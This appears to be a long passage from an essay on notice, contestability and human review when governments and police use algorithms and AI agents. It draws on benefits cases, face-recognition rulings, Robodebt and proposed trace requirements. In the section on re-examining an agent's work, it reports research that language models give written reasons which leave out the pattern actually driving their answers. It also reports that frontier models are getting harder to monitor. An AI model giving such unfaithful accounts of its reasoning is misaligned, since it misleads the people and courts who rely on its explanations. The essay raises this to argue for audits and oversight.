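Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. About 3,600 people were in the program when a group of them challenged how the state set their budgets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the process. An assessor visited each person, filled in a form about six pages long and entered the answers into a program called the budget tool. The tool started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total, which it exported into a notice.

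According to an earlier order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, participants learned from the notice that the department had calculated their budget from the assessor's form, and they received copies of the form and the calculation. But the notice did not explain why a budget had fallen, so someone whose needs had not changed could not easily tell whether the assessor had made a mistake or the state had changed its formula. The state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs.

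The trial court stopped the state from cutting budgets without proper notice. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). Judge Smith wrote for the court, and Judge Clifton dissented in part.

Once the plaintiffs could examine the tool, they found problems that no individual notice would have revealed. The department had started with 3,512 participant records but could use only 733. Its own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of participants too little money, but the department had never checked how many. Staff used to reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed before the state abolished the process. Like the MiDAS appeal figure, this one covers only people who chose to complain.

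In 2016 the trial court held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process. It ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The department also had to write standards for deciding appeals and give reasons when it rejected one at the first stage. Before confirming a cut, it had to find each participant a competent person who would commit to helping them. One service coordinator had testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, so even a perfect written explanation would not have been enough for them.

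The assessors also used a copyrighted booklet to score people's abilities. Participants could look at the relevant answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared lost sales and people "teaching to the test". The judge said a protective order, which limits who may see or share a document, could address most of these concerns. The judge added that participants usually needed only the scoring pages.

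The issue came up again when Idaho considered a replacement tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading its manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), a magistrate judge held that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".

### Arkansas and notice to the public

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set weekly hours of home care for people with severe physical disabilities. That year the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

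Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours. State law required agencies to announce a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The department had announced its new care program without saying there that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In 2018 the trial court struck down the rule, and the state later moved to another assessment system.

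The Arkansas ruling rested on the state's rulemaking law, not on the Due Process Clause. When a government changes a rule for everyone, the Constitution requires little or no individual process. After Congress reduced a deduction used to calculate food stamp benefits, Massachusetts sent recipients a general notice that did not say how much each family would lose. The US Supreme Court upheld the notice in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), reasoning that the legislative process had provided all the process the change required.

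Individual and public notice help people find different errors. A recipient who gets a letter with his answers and his new hours can correct a wrong answer, but he is unlikely to discover that the algorithm works badly for everyone with his diagnosis. The Verge reported that the Arkansas software miscalculated hours for hundreds of people because it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. If the state had announced the algorithm before using it, doctors and disability groups could have asked about such conditions. An announcement might not have exposed a coding error, though, so the state also needed to test the software.

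Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor, explained in *Technological Due Process* (2008) why software tends to escape both kinds of notice. A programmer who turns a policy into code has to settle questions the policy left open, and may get the policy wrong. Either way the programmer makes a new rule, which the agency doesn't announce because it thinks of the work as technical. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron proposed audit trails so that individuals could learn which rules decided their cases. She also proposed testing and public access to source code so that outsiders could find bad rules.

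Her account applies only partly to AI agents. A ready-made prompt that selects people with more than two arrests in two years is a rule in her sense, and a police department could publish it. But an agent may choose its own criteria during a search, so no rule exists beforehand. The department could still announce which databases the agent may search, which tasks officers may give it and how well the agent performed in tests. The man in the burglary example would then know that such a tool existed, but not that it had selected him.

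### Florida's Medicaid letters

A recent Florida case specifies in more detail than *Barry* or *K.W.* what an individual notice must contain. Pandemic rules that had kept people enrolled in Medicaid ended in March 2023, and over the next year Florida rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people. Families who lost coverage sued on behalf of the roughly 500,000 people the state had removed because of income without stating the income or the limit it had used.

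Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for the plaintiffs in *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), finding that the notices "border on the incomprehensible". They listed members of the same family in different unlabeled sections and gave stock reasons. Even people who knew the state's computer system well struggled at times to explain the notices.

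Florida argued that people could find the missing details elsewhere. *FHJP Court Victory*, a 2026 fact sheet from the Florida Health Justice Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, reports that the state also relied on a presumption that everyone knows the law. The judge found that the call center blocked most calls before the caller could join a queue, and that its agents did not decide eligibility. She would have ruled the same way if the phones had worked, because the state has to provide its reasons without being asked. An appeals court had warned in 1974 that otherwise only "the aggressive" would find out why they lost their benefits.

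Her order requires every notice that ends coverage because of income to state:

- whose coverage will end;
- the household size and income that the state used;
- the category of coverage the person had and, if it changed, why;
- where to find the other categories the state considered and their income limits.

People who know which category the state used can spot errors that the income figure alone would not show. For example, if the state wrongly ends a new mother's postpartum coverage early, it may test her under a stricter income limit and then tell her that she earns too much. Her income figure would be correct, so if she saw only that, she would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

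The last item on the list is a compromise: the judge let the state link to a general table because Florida's computer system apparently did not save the limits it had applied or the other categories it had tested. An AI agent that discards its rejected results would create the same problem, because nobody could include them in a notice later.

The judge declined to restore coverage to all 500,000 people, since many were no longer eligible. The state instead had to send them corrected notices and restore coverage for anyone it did not notify in time. *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that Florida had objected to the cost of individual notices, but the judge pointed out that its computers already held the details. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the order, and corrected notices were due by May 1, according to the Florida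 Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026). The state then fixed within months the notices it had said it could not fix, according to *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026). Florida's prediction about cost was badly wrong, and governments often make similar predictions when a court applies the third *Mathews* factor.

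In their *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), the state's lawyers, Bardos, Moore and Lukis, argued that the judge should have relied on *Mullane* instead of rulings derived from *Mathews*. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed her decision on November 4, 2026, and her order remains in force, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

The judge distinguished Florida's decisions from changes that affect everyone, like the one in *Atkins*. Decisions about one person's circumstances call for more detailed notice because the facts may be wrong. An agent's finding about a suspect is that kind of decision. But her ruling also depended on *Goldberg*, which no court has extended to suspects in an investigation.

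### Delayed notice in police work

Officers who search a home normally leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. A federal law from 2001 lets a judge postpone this notice if immediate notice could endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or seriously harm the investigation in some other way. The first delay usually lasts up to 30 days. Judges can extend it, normally by up to 90 days at a time, if the government shows a continuing need.

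Police can also get a person's data from a company without telling the person, and a judge can forbid the company to tell him. When Microsoft challenged these gag orders in 2016, it reported receiving 2,576 of them in 18 months, 68% of which had no end date. The Justice Department responded in 2017 by telling prosecutors to seek orders of no more than a year in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

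People charged with a crime learn much more. They receive any evidence in their favor and many of the records that prosecutors plan to use. But no general rule requires prosecutors to explain how police first came to suspect the defendant. Defendants who plead guilty may learn less. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows prosecutors to make a plea agreement without first disclosing evidence that would undermine their witnesses.

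### Parallel construction and the driving-pattern stops

Police sometimes give a suspect an account of the investigation that leaves out how it began, a practice known as parallel construction. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from wiretaps, informants and phone records to other agencies, and told agents to leave the unit out of their reports, affidavits and testimony. In a typical case, the unit would tell local police to watch for a certain truck. Officers would find a traffic violation, stop the truck and search it, and the case file would begin with the stop.

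The method works because of *Whren v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a stop for a real traffic violation is lawful whatever the officer's motive. A driver stopped for failing to signal therefore gains little in court by proving that the officer was looking for drugs.

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was doing something similar with driving patterns. The agency collects plate reads from a large network of cameras, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The officer gives the driver an ordinary reason, such as speeding, a missed turn signal or an air freshener blocking the view. According to the AP, the Border Patrol tried to keep the plate readers out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing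 details.

In 2022, a sheriff's deputy stopped one driver, Alek Schott of Houston, near San Antonio, supposedly for drifting over a lane marking. The deputy searched his truck for more than an hour and found nothing. Schott sued and learned through the lawsuit that the deputy had acted at the Border Patrol's request.

Schott had notice of the stop, and a reason for it, from the moment the deputy walked up to his window. But the reason he was given let him dispute only whether his tires had crossed the line, not the real issue of whether a short trip toward the border was suspicious.

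Officials defend parallel construction by saying it protects sensitive sources, and they point out that evidence from a lawful stop is real however the police chose the car. That defense assumes the original tip was lawful, which a judge cannot check without knowing about it. Concealing the tip also hides how well the algorithm performs, because courts mostly see the stops that produced an arrest. If an algorithm led to 50 fruitless searches for every one that found drugs, a judge who heard only about the successful search would have no reason to doubt the algorithm.

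An AI agent makes it easier to conceal how an investigation began. A detective who receives a lead from an agent overnight can look for a second, ordinary reason to investigate the same person and write up only that reason. Even a detective who doesn't mean to hide anything might leave the agent out of the report because it seems no more worth mentioning than a search engine.

### How long secrecy can last

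The risk that a suspect will flee or destroy evidence is a reason to delay notice, not to withhold it altogether. Once police have arrested the burglary suspect and searched the house, he can no longer hide the stolen goods there. An accomplice who is still free might justify a longer delay, which a judge could grant for a fixed period.

People who learn how a system works can use that knowledge to avoid it even after the case ends. Burglars who learned that an agent ignores cars with out-of-state plates could exploit this for years. This risk mainly justifies protecting the general method. The suspect can still learn which car the agent chose and which record gave his address without learning how it would treat every other car. If he needs to know more about the method, a judge can use a protective order, as in Idaho.

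If a protective order lets a lawyer see the method but not discuss it with her client, she could miss an error that only the client would recognize. Wherever possible, the order should therefore leave her free to discuss the facts about the client with him.

### People who are never charged

When an investigation involves no deprivation of liberty or property and leads to no charges, the person investigated usually has no constitutional right to learn about it. This also makes the investigation hard to challenge on other grounds. Schott found out only because police stopped him and he could afford to pursue a lawsuit.

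Under federal wiretap law, a judge must generally have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, whether or not they are charged. The judge can also have other people notified if police recorded their conversations, and can postpone notice for good reason. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights similarly said that authorities should notify people after secret surveillance as soon as they can do so without defeating its purpose. The court treats notice as one of several safeguards, and a country may not need it if people can complain without proving they were under surveillance.

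The wiretap rule would be a reasonable model for AI agents, but not for notifying everyone whose data an agent processes. Police would have to look up who owned every gray sedan near the burglary before they could notify the owners, which would intrude on people they could otherwise have left anonymous. Many recipients would also worry about a search that had no effect on them. Public notice, with yearly figures for searches, leads and arrests, would suit these people better.

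The argument for individual notice is stronger when an AI agent has identified someone and police have kept a profile of him, used it to question or stop him, or shared it with another agency. He may face consequences from a mistake he could correct. Police could write to him when the case closes, or after a fixed period if it stays open, unless a judge allows a further delay.

### A notice for the burglary suspect

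The benefits cases suggest what police should tell someone when an AI agent contributed to his arrest or a search of his home. The table applies those cases' requirements to the burglary case.

| Part of the notice | What the suspect would learn |
|---|---|
| Decision | Police arrested him for a burglary on a stated date. An AI agent, identified by product and version, had recommended the arrest. |
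| Task | A named detective gave the agent a recording and asked it to identify the burglar. |
| Facts | The agent relied on part of a license plate, a blurred camera still, a booking photograph of him, and commercial records linking him to the address of a gray sedan's owner. |
| Alternatives | Several sedans fitted the partial plate, and the face search returned other people. |
| Method | The notice explains why the agent chose this sedan and this face, as far as the trace reveals, and gives any measured error rates. |
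| Human checks | The notice states who checked each finding, against what evidence and when, or that nobody did. |
| Answer | He can ask for the trace through his lawyer, and send corrections to a named official who can act on them. |

No US court has required a notice like this, and a warrant does not have to describe the software behind it. The list is a proposal based on what people needed in the benefits cases, where they were already entitled to detailed notice.

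Police could give the judge the same information in the warrant application without alerting the suspect. The judge could then ask about the other sedans in time to prevent a wrongful arrest. The suspect should receive this information at his first court appearance unless the judge finds a specific reason to wait, and in any case before he has to decide whether to plead guilty.

Writing the notice should not take long if the department has kept the trace. An agent could produce a draft in seconds, but a person should check each statement against the trace. If the trace does not show why the agent chose one sedan over the others, the department should say so in the notice.

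With this information, the suspect might say that he moved out of the sedan owner's house two years ago and that the commercial records are outdated. If he knew only that police suspected him of burglary, he could deny it, but he would have no reason to mention his old address.

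## Contestability: what it takes to challenge an agent's findings

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision. Suppose the burglary suspect says that he moved out of the sedan owner's house two years ago. His answer helps him only if someone checks it and a decision-maker can change the outcome. He also needs access to the evidence and reasoning behind the decision, time and help to prepare his answer, and a fair burden of proof.

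*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), which followed a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, lists the ways an automated decision can go wrong. Developers may have trained the system on bad data, or its rules may misstate the law. The facts about the person may be false or irrelevant. An official may misread the output. A probabilistic tool will also sometimes be wrong even without any of these faults. Different errors take different evidence to expose. A suspect can correct his address from memory, but he would need test results to show that an agent picks the wrong car one time in ten.

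Landau and colleagues recommend that an agency be able to reproduce any decision that someone challenges. They also recommend that people be free to raise legally relevant facts even if the software ignored them, and that contractors not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets. The recommendations cover systems that lead to "increased scrutiny in a policing or enforcement context", so they would reach many agents whose work never amounts to a deprivation. But the recommendations have no legal force. Landau and colleagues called for binding federal standards that would build on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Courts have had to settle some of the same points case by case.

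### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers using a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from students' test results. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. The difference, divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), gave an index that placed each teacher in one of five groups. The cutoff for the bottom group was −2, so a difference of a few hundredths could determine whether a teacher was in it. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

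SAS would not show its software to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that recalculating one score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the judge relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Nobody could retest their urine because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that due process entitled them to a test of their own, and that questioning the laboratory's director was no substitute. The Houston judge thought the teachers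 had an even stronger case, because another laboratory can retest a urine sample but nobody outside SAS could recalculate a teacher's score.

The district objected that the Constitution does not let teachers put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge answered that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then fire people based on SAS's scores.

The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, teachers had a right to check the calculation but no right to a good measure of their teaching. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the national teachers' union, AFT, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

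### *Loomis*: a secret score with a warning attached

Wisconsin's highest court had been more tolerant of secrecy a year earlier. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited them anyway when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

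Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company kept its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence because he could check the answers that went into the tool, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the score. But the court required a written warning in every later sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Among other things, the warning must inform judges that the method is secret and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

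A warning may make a judge more cautious, but it does not help anyone find out whether a particular score is wrong. Loomis's expert testified that the court did not even know which state's population the tool had compared Loomis with.

The Houston and Wisconsin rulings are easier to reconcile in light of how much each score mattered. The Houston judge did not believe that a hearing officer could disregard the number the district used to define a bad teacher, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted that the score had only supported a decision the sentencing judge would have made anyway. That distinction gives agencies a reason to describe any output as one factor among several, and a detective can nearly always describe an AI agent's lead that way.

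### *Arteaga* and *Miles*: the right to examine a face search

The day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. State analysts ran a face search on a still from the security video, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst chose a different still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two store employees then picked Arteaga's photograph from sets the detectives had put together.

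Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, every edited copy of the still, the full list of candidates, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, and the trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because New York held the material and partly because the prosecution planned to rely on the witnesses rather than the software.

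In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the state's Appellate Division reversed. The court reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses had looked at a set of photographs that did not include the robber, so a bad search could have contaminated the evidence that seemed to confirm it. The court also held that New York's analysts became part of the prosecution team by running the search, so prosecutors had to get the material from them. The court did not exclude the witnesses' identifications.

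A right of access is of little use to a defendant who has to stay in jail to exercise it. Arteaga won the argument but never got the information, which prosecutors said they could not supply, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

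In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the earlier ruling. An informant had given police the Instagram name of a man seen near a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and a face search on his profile picture led them to Tybear Miles. Prosecutors argued that the search was only an investigative tool and that they would not use it at trial. The court held that they must still disclose which tool police used and how, including the tool's version and published error rates, the images used and the candidates returned. It expects defendants to need at least this much in most cases. If the state gives good reason to protect source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must show a "particularized need" to obtain them.

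Drawing the line there harms defendants less than it may seem to. The source code of a face recognition program reveals little about why two faces matched, because the program learned its measurements from data. Test results and the list of other candidates are usually more useful. In Miles's case, one search ranked him eighth out of ten, while another put five photographs of him in the first five places. When prosecutors asked, the state police had no record of a request in the case. The defense therefore had two conflicting results and no record of where either came from.

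### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

The European Union's Court of Justice dealt with secrecy in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

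The CJEU held that an explanation of an automated decision must let the person affected understand and challenge it (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over a formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that a country cannot settle the question in advance with a blanket exemption, as Austria had tried to do.

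A separate EU directive, not this law, covers police who are investigating crimes, but the kind of explanation the court suggested would still suit an agent well. The burglary suspect would benefit from learning that the agent would not have connected him to the sedan without the commercial address record. But someone would have to confirm this by running the agent without that record, because the agent's own account of what it would have done is only a guess.

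### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australians on welfare report their income every two weeks, and their payments depend on it. From 2015, a government scheme later known as Robodebt compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two seemed to conflict, the government asked the person to explain. When people did not reply or could not produce old payslips, it assumed they had earned their income evenly over the period, much as MiDAS did in Michigan.

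Suppose a woman collects $550 a fortnight in benefits for half the year while she has no work, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Suppose also that the rules cut benefits by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

- her income for the year: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- the fortnightly average: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000
- the supposed overpayment each fortnight: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450
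- the alleged debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850

Under Robodebt, a person who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing had to prove it with payslips that could be several years old. Before the scheme, officials had often obtained such records directly from employers. Robodebt saved officials that work by leaving it to the people accused, and it treated their silence as confirmation of the debt.

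Under Australian law, the government had to establish that a debt existed. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in March 2017 that averaged income could not do this. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. People who challenged their debts could win, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The method was not defeated in court until November 2019, when the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato and the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid.

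In 2021, a judge approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, which it had to repay. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to people it had pursued.

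At a criminal trial in the United States, the prosecution formally bears the burden of proof, as it should. In practice, the burden can shift to the accused much earlier. Angela Lipps left jail in Fargo only after her lawyer had found evidence that she had been in Tennessee. An agent can link a man to an address in seconds, but he may need weeks to find an old lease that disproves the link, especially if he is in jail. Police should have to confirm the address before relying on it.

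### Why an agent's work is hard to re-examine

A laboratory can retest a urine sample if it still has one, and SAS could have recalculated a teacher's score. Even the company that built an agent may be unable to reproduce its findings. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so two runs that start from the same recording can search different databases and end with different suspects. By the time of trial, the vendor may have replaced the model and the records may be gone. Flock's default has been to delete plate reads after 30 days, which could erase the records of the other gray sedans before a defense lawyer knew to ask for them.

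*Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) proposes that courts keep a snapshot of the algorithm and the data behind every risk score. A police department cannot take a snapshot of every outside database an agent might search, but it can save what each query returned, which would let an expert reconstruct the agent's run without repeating it.

Repeating the run is still a useful test of the agent's consistency. Suppose an expert gives the agent the same saved records 100 times, and it chooses the suspect's sedan in 55 runs and another sedan in 45. The original draft may have sounded certain, but the choice was close to a coin toss. If the agent chose the same sedan all 100 times, that would show only that it was consistent, since it could be making the same mistake every time.

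The agent's written reasons do not reliably explain why it made the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned toward A on new questions and justified wrong answers with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Reading a model's intermediate reasoning is also becoming less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

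Constitutional law gives defendants little help when records disappear. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police failed to refrigerate clothing from a sexual assault, so the defense could not get useful test results from it. The US Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defendant violates due process only if police acted in bad faith. Youngblood's conviction stood until better DNA testing cleared him in 2000. A court would probably apply the same rule to a trace that a vendor deleted on schedule, so the duty to keep it has to come from a statute, a contract or department policy.

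### What a usable trace contains

Thirty experts met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the risks of AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports their conclusions, which are expert judgments, not measurements. One concern was that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important events happened several steps earlier. Another was that a different company may hold the logs.

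For a police agent, the trace should include at least:

- the officer's request, the agent's standing instructions, and any limits from a warrant;
- the versions and settings of the model and of every tool it used;
- each query in order, with the time and the database;
- everything each query returned, including the candidates the agent dropped, their scores, and the date of each record;
- the notes and summaries that one step passed to the next;
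- what any person saw, changed or approved, and when;
- a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the file.

In the burglary case, the saved results would show how many sedans fitted the partial plate. The dates would show that the address record was more than two years old. The agent's notes might show that it wrote "probable match" after the face search and that a later summary left out "probable".

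A trace this complete would also contain the license plates, photographs and addresses of people who had nothing to do with the burglary. Jenkins and colleagues suggest storing such logs in layers and disclosing only what each reader needs. A court could start by giving the defense the other candidates' scores without their names. It should release the names if one of the candidates might be the burglar, because a defendant is entitled to argue that someone else did it.

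### Does due process require interpretable AI?

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, would avoid many of these problems by choosing a different kind of model. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) presents his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are entitled to know the basis of a decision that takes their liberty or property, and to answer it.
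2. A black-box system does not disclose which factors it relied on.
3. Interpretable systems, which show each factor and its weight, perform just as well.
4. Therefore the government should use interpretable systems unless it can justify an exception.

Premise 3 matters most under the *Mathews* test because it means that the government could provide better process without losing accuracy. Garrett developed the argument with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) goes further and argues that black boxes do worse on the error-prone data common in criminal justice.

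The evidence for premise 3 is good for tools like COMPAS, which make a prediction from a short list of facts. Rudin and colleagues found that three simple rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Wisconsin could have used rules like these and shown them to Loomis. But no interpretable model can read a case file, decide which database to search next and write up what it finds. Garrett's presumption would therefore mean doing without agents built on language models, at least for some tasks.

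Defenders of these agents can reply that people do not need to understand the model if they can check its work. Genesis links each answer to its source, so a detective who gets a quotation from a jail call can listen to the call. When nobody can check a finding directly, defenders can point to tests of the agent's reliability. Courts already accept such testing for drug-sniffing dogs, which also cannot explain their alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's success in controlled tests can be enough reason to trust its alert, provided the defendant has a chance to challenge the evidence.

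The reply works for a finding that a source can prove or disprove. It fails when the error is an omission, because the links don't lead to records the agent dropped or never looked for. It also fails when the agent has to choose. Even if every plate read behind the choice of sedan is genuine, the links don't explain why the agent preferred that car to the others. Testing could show that the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time, but not whether it did so in this case. The results would also apply only to the version tested.

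Courts don't demand full interpretability from detectives, whose reasons can also be incomplete or mistaken, though a detective can answer questions under oath about which cars he ruled out. Source links, a full trace and good test results are a reasonable substitute for an interpretable model when an agent only finds and translates records. Garrett's argument is much stronger when the agent ranks suspects or recommends an arrest. A department could leave those choices to a person, or to a short published rule, and still use the agent to collect the records.

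### Who gets to use these rights

Most of this assumes a defendant who is willing to contest the case. According to the Pew Research Center, about 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in fiscal 2022, and about 2% went to trial. Loomis and Arteaga both pleaded guilty. Prosecutors should therefore disclose the trace with the notice, before the defendant has to decide on a plea.

Defendants also cannot ask for the trace of an agent they do not know about. A Washington Post investigation, cited in Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*, found that police obscured their use of face recognition from the people they charged. Even after *Arteaga*, prosecutors in New Jersey kept telling public defenders that they had no information about the software. "The defense is not supposed to be a regulatory agency," Tamar Lerer, who leads the forensic science unit at the state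 public defender's office, told New Jersey Monitor.

Leads that police drop before charging anyone never come before a judge. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how often people challenge a system's decisions, because a high rate may indicate a flaw. For AI agents used by police, a low rate would offer little reassurance when most of the people affected don't know there is anything to challenge.

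Someone other than the suspect therefore has to check the agent's work. An inspector general or outside auditor could take a random sample of an agent's leads each year, including the abandoned ones, compare the traces with what police later learned, and publish the error rate. The auditor would also need the power to have old cases reopened, or a discovery like Carney's could again help one person and leave the method in use. Audits and reopenings both depend on how long the records last. Michigan could identify and reverse tens of thousands of fraud findings years later because it still had the files.

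## Human decision: when a signature counts as one

An audit finds an AI agent's errors after they have affected people. Vendors and police departments usually say there is an earlier safeguard because a human makes the decision. They may mean that someone can stop the software, that someone decides the outcome, or that someone answers for it afterwards, and any one of these can be true without the others.

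The director of Michigan's unemployment agency could stop MiDAS from making automatic fraud findings, and eventually did. But she had not decided the individual cases, and she did not have to pay damages for them.

Someone can also be responsible for a decision that no human made. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever puts an agent to work should answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. They think approving each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they propose that people set its limits in advance, including when it must stop and ask. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. On these terms, a police chief could accept full responsibility for an investigative agent without any officer concluding that a particular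 man probably committed a burglary.

### What makes a review meaningful

Meaningful review is review by a person who has the evidence, time, competence, independence and authority to reach a different result. A department can check each of these without asking reviewers whether they were careful:

- **Evidence:** The reviewer opened the underlying material, including results the system rejected, and the log shows it.
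- **Time:** Her caseload left her long enough to read what she opened.
- **Competence:** She knows what could make a finding wrong, such as a fake ID that shows someone else's face.
- **Independence:** Disagreeing costs her no more than agreeing. CSG's plan for Michigan, with its extra approval for overruling the software, would have failed here.
- **Authority:** She can reject the result or reopen an earlier step. Debra Singleton's collections staff could do neither.

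A recorded human approval is a nominal sign-off if the reviewer would have approved a wrong result from the machine just as readily as a right one. A department can look for nominal sign-offs by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. The approval rate alone is harder to interpret, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything from a very accurate system.

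No US court has adopted these five conditions as a single test, but long before computers were involved, courts asked whether officials had really made the decisions they signed. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had limited their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The statute promised them a "full hearing". The Supreme Court held that subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but the official who decided had to "consider and appraise" it himself. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision. The two rulings create a duty that is hard to enforce. A log of what a reviewer opened would help, because a court could consult it without asking the reviewer how she decided.

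The Court has also cared more about who decided than about whose name was on the form. Federal law requires the Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general he designates, to authorize each wiretap application. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), an aide had approved an application in the Attorney General's name, and the Court excluded the evidence. In *United States v. Chavez*, decided the same day, the Attorney General had approved the application but the paperwork named someone else as the approving official, and the Court allowed the evidence.

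### Florida's red-light cameras

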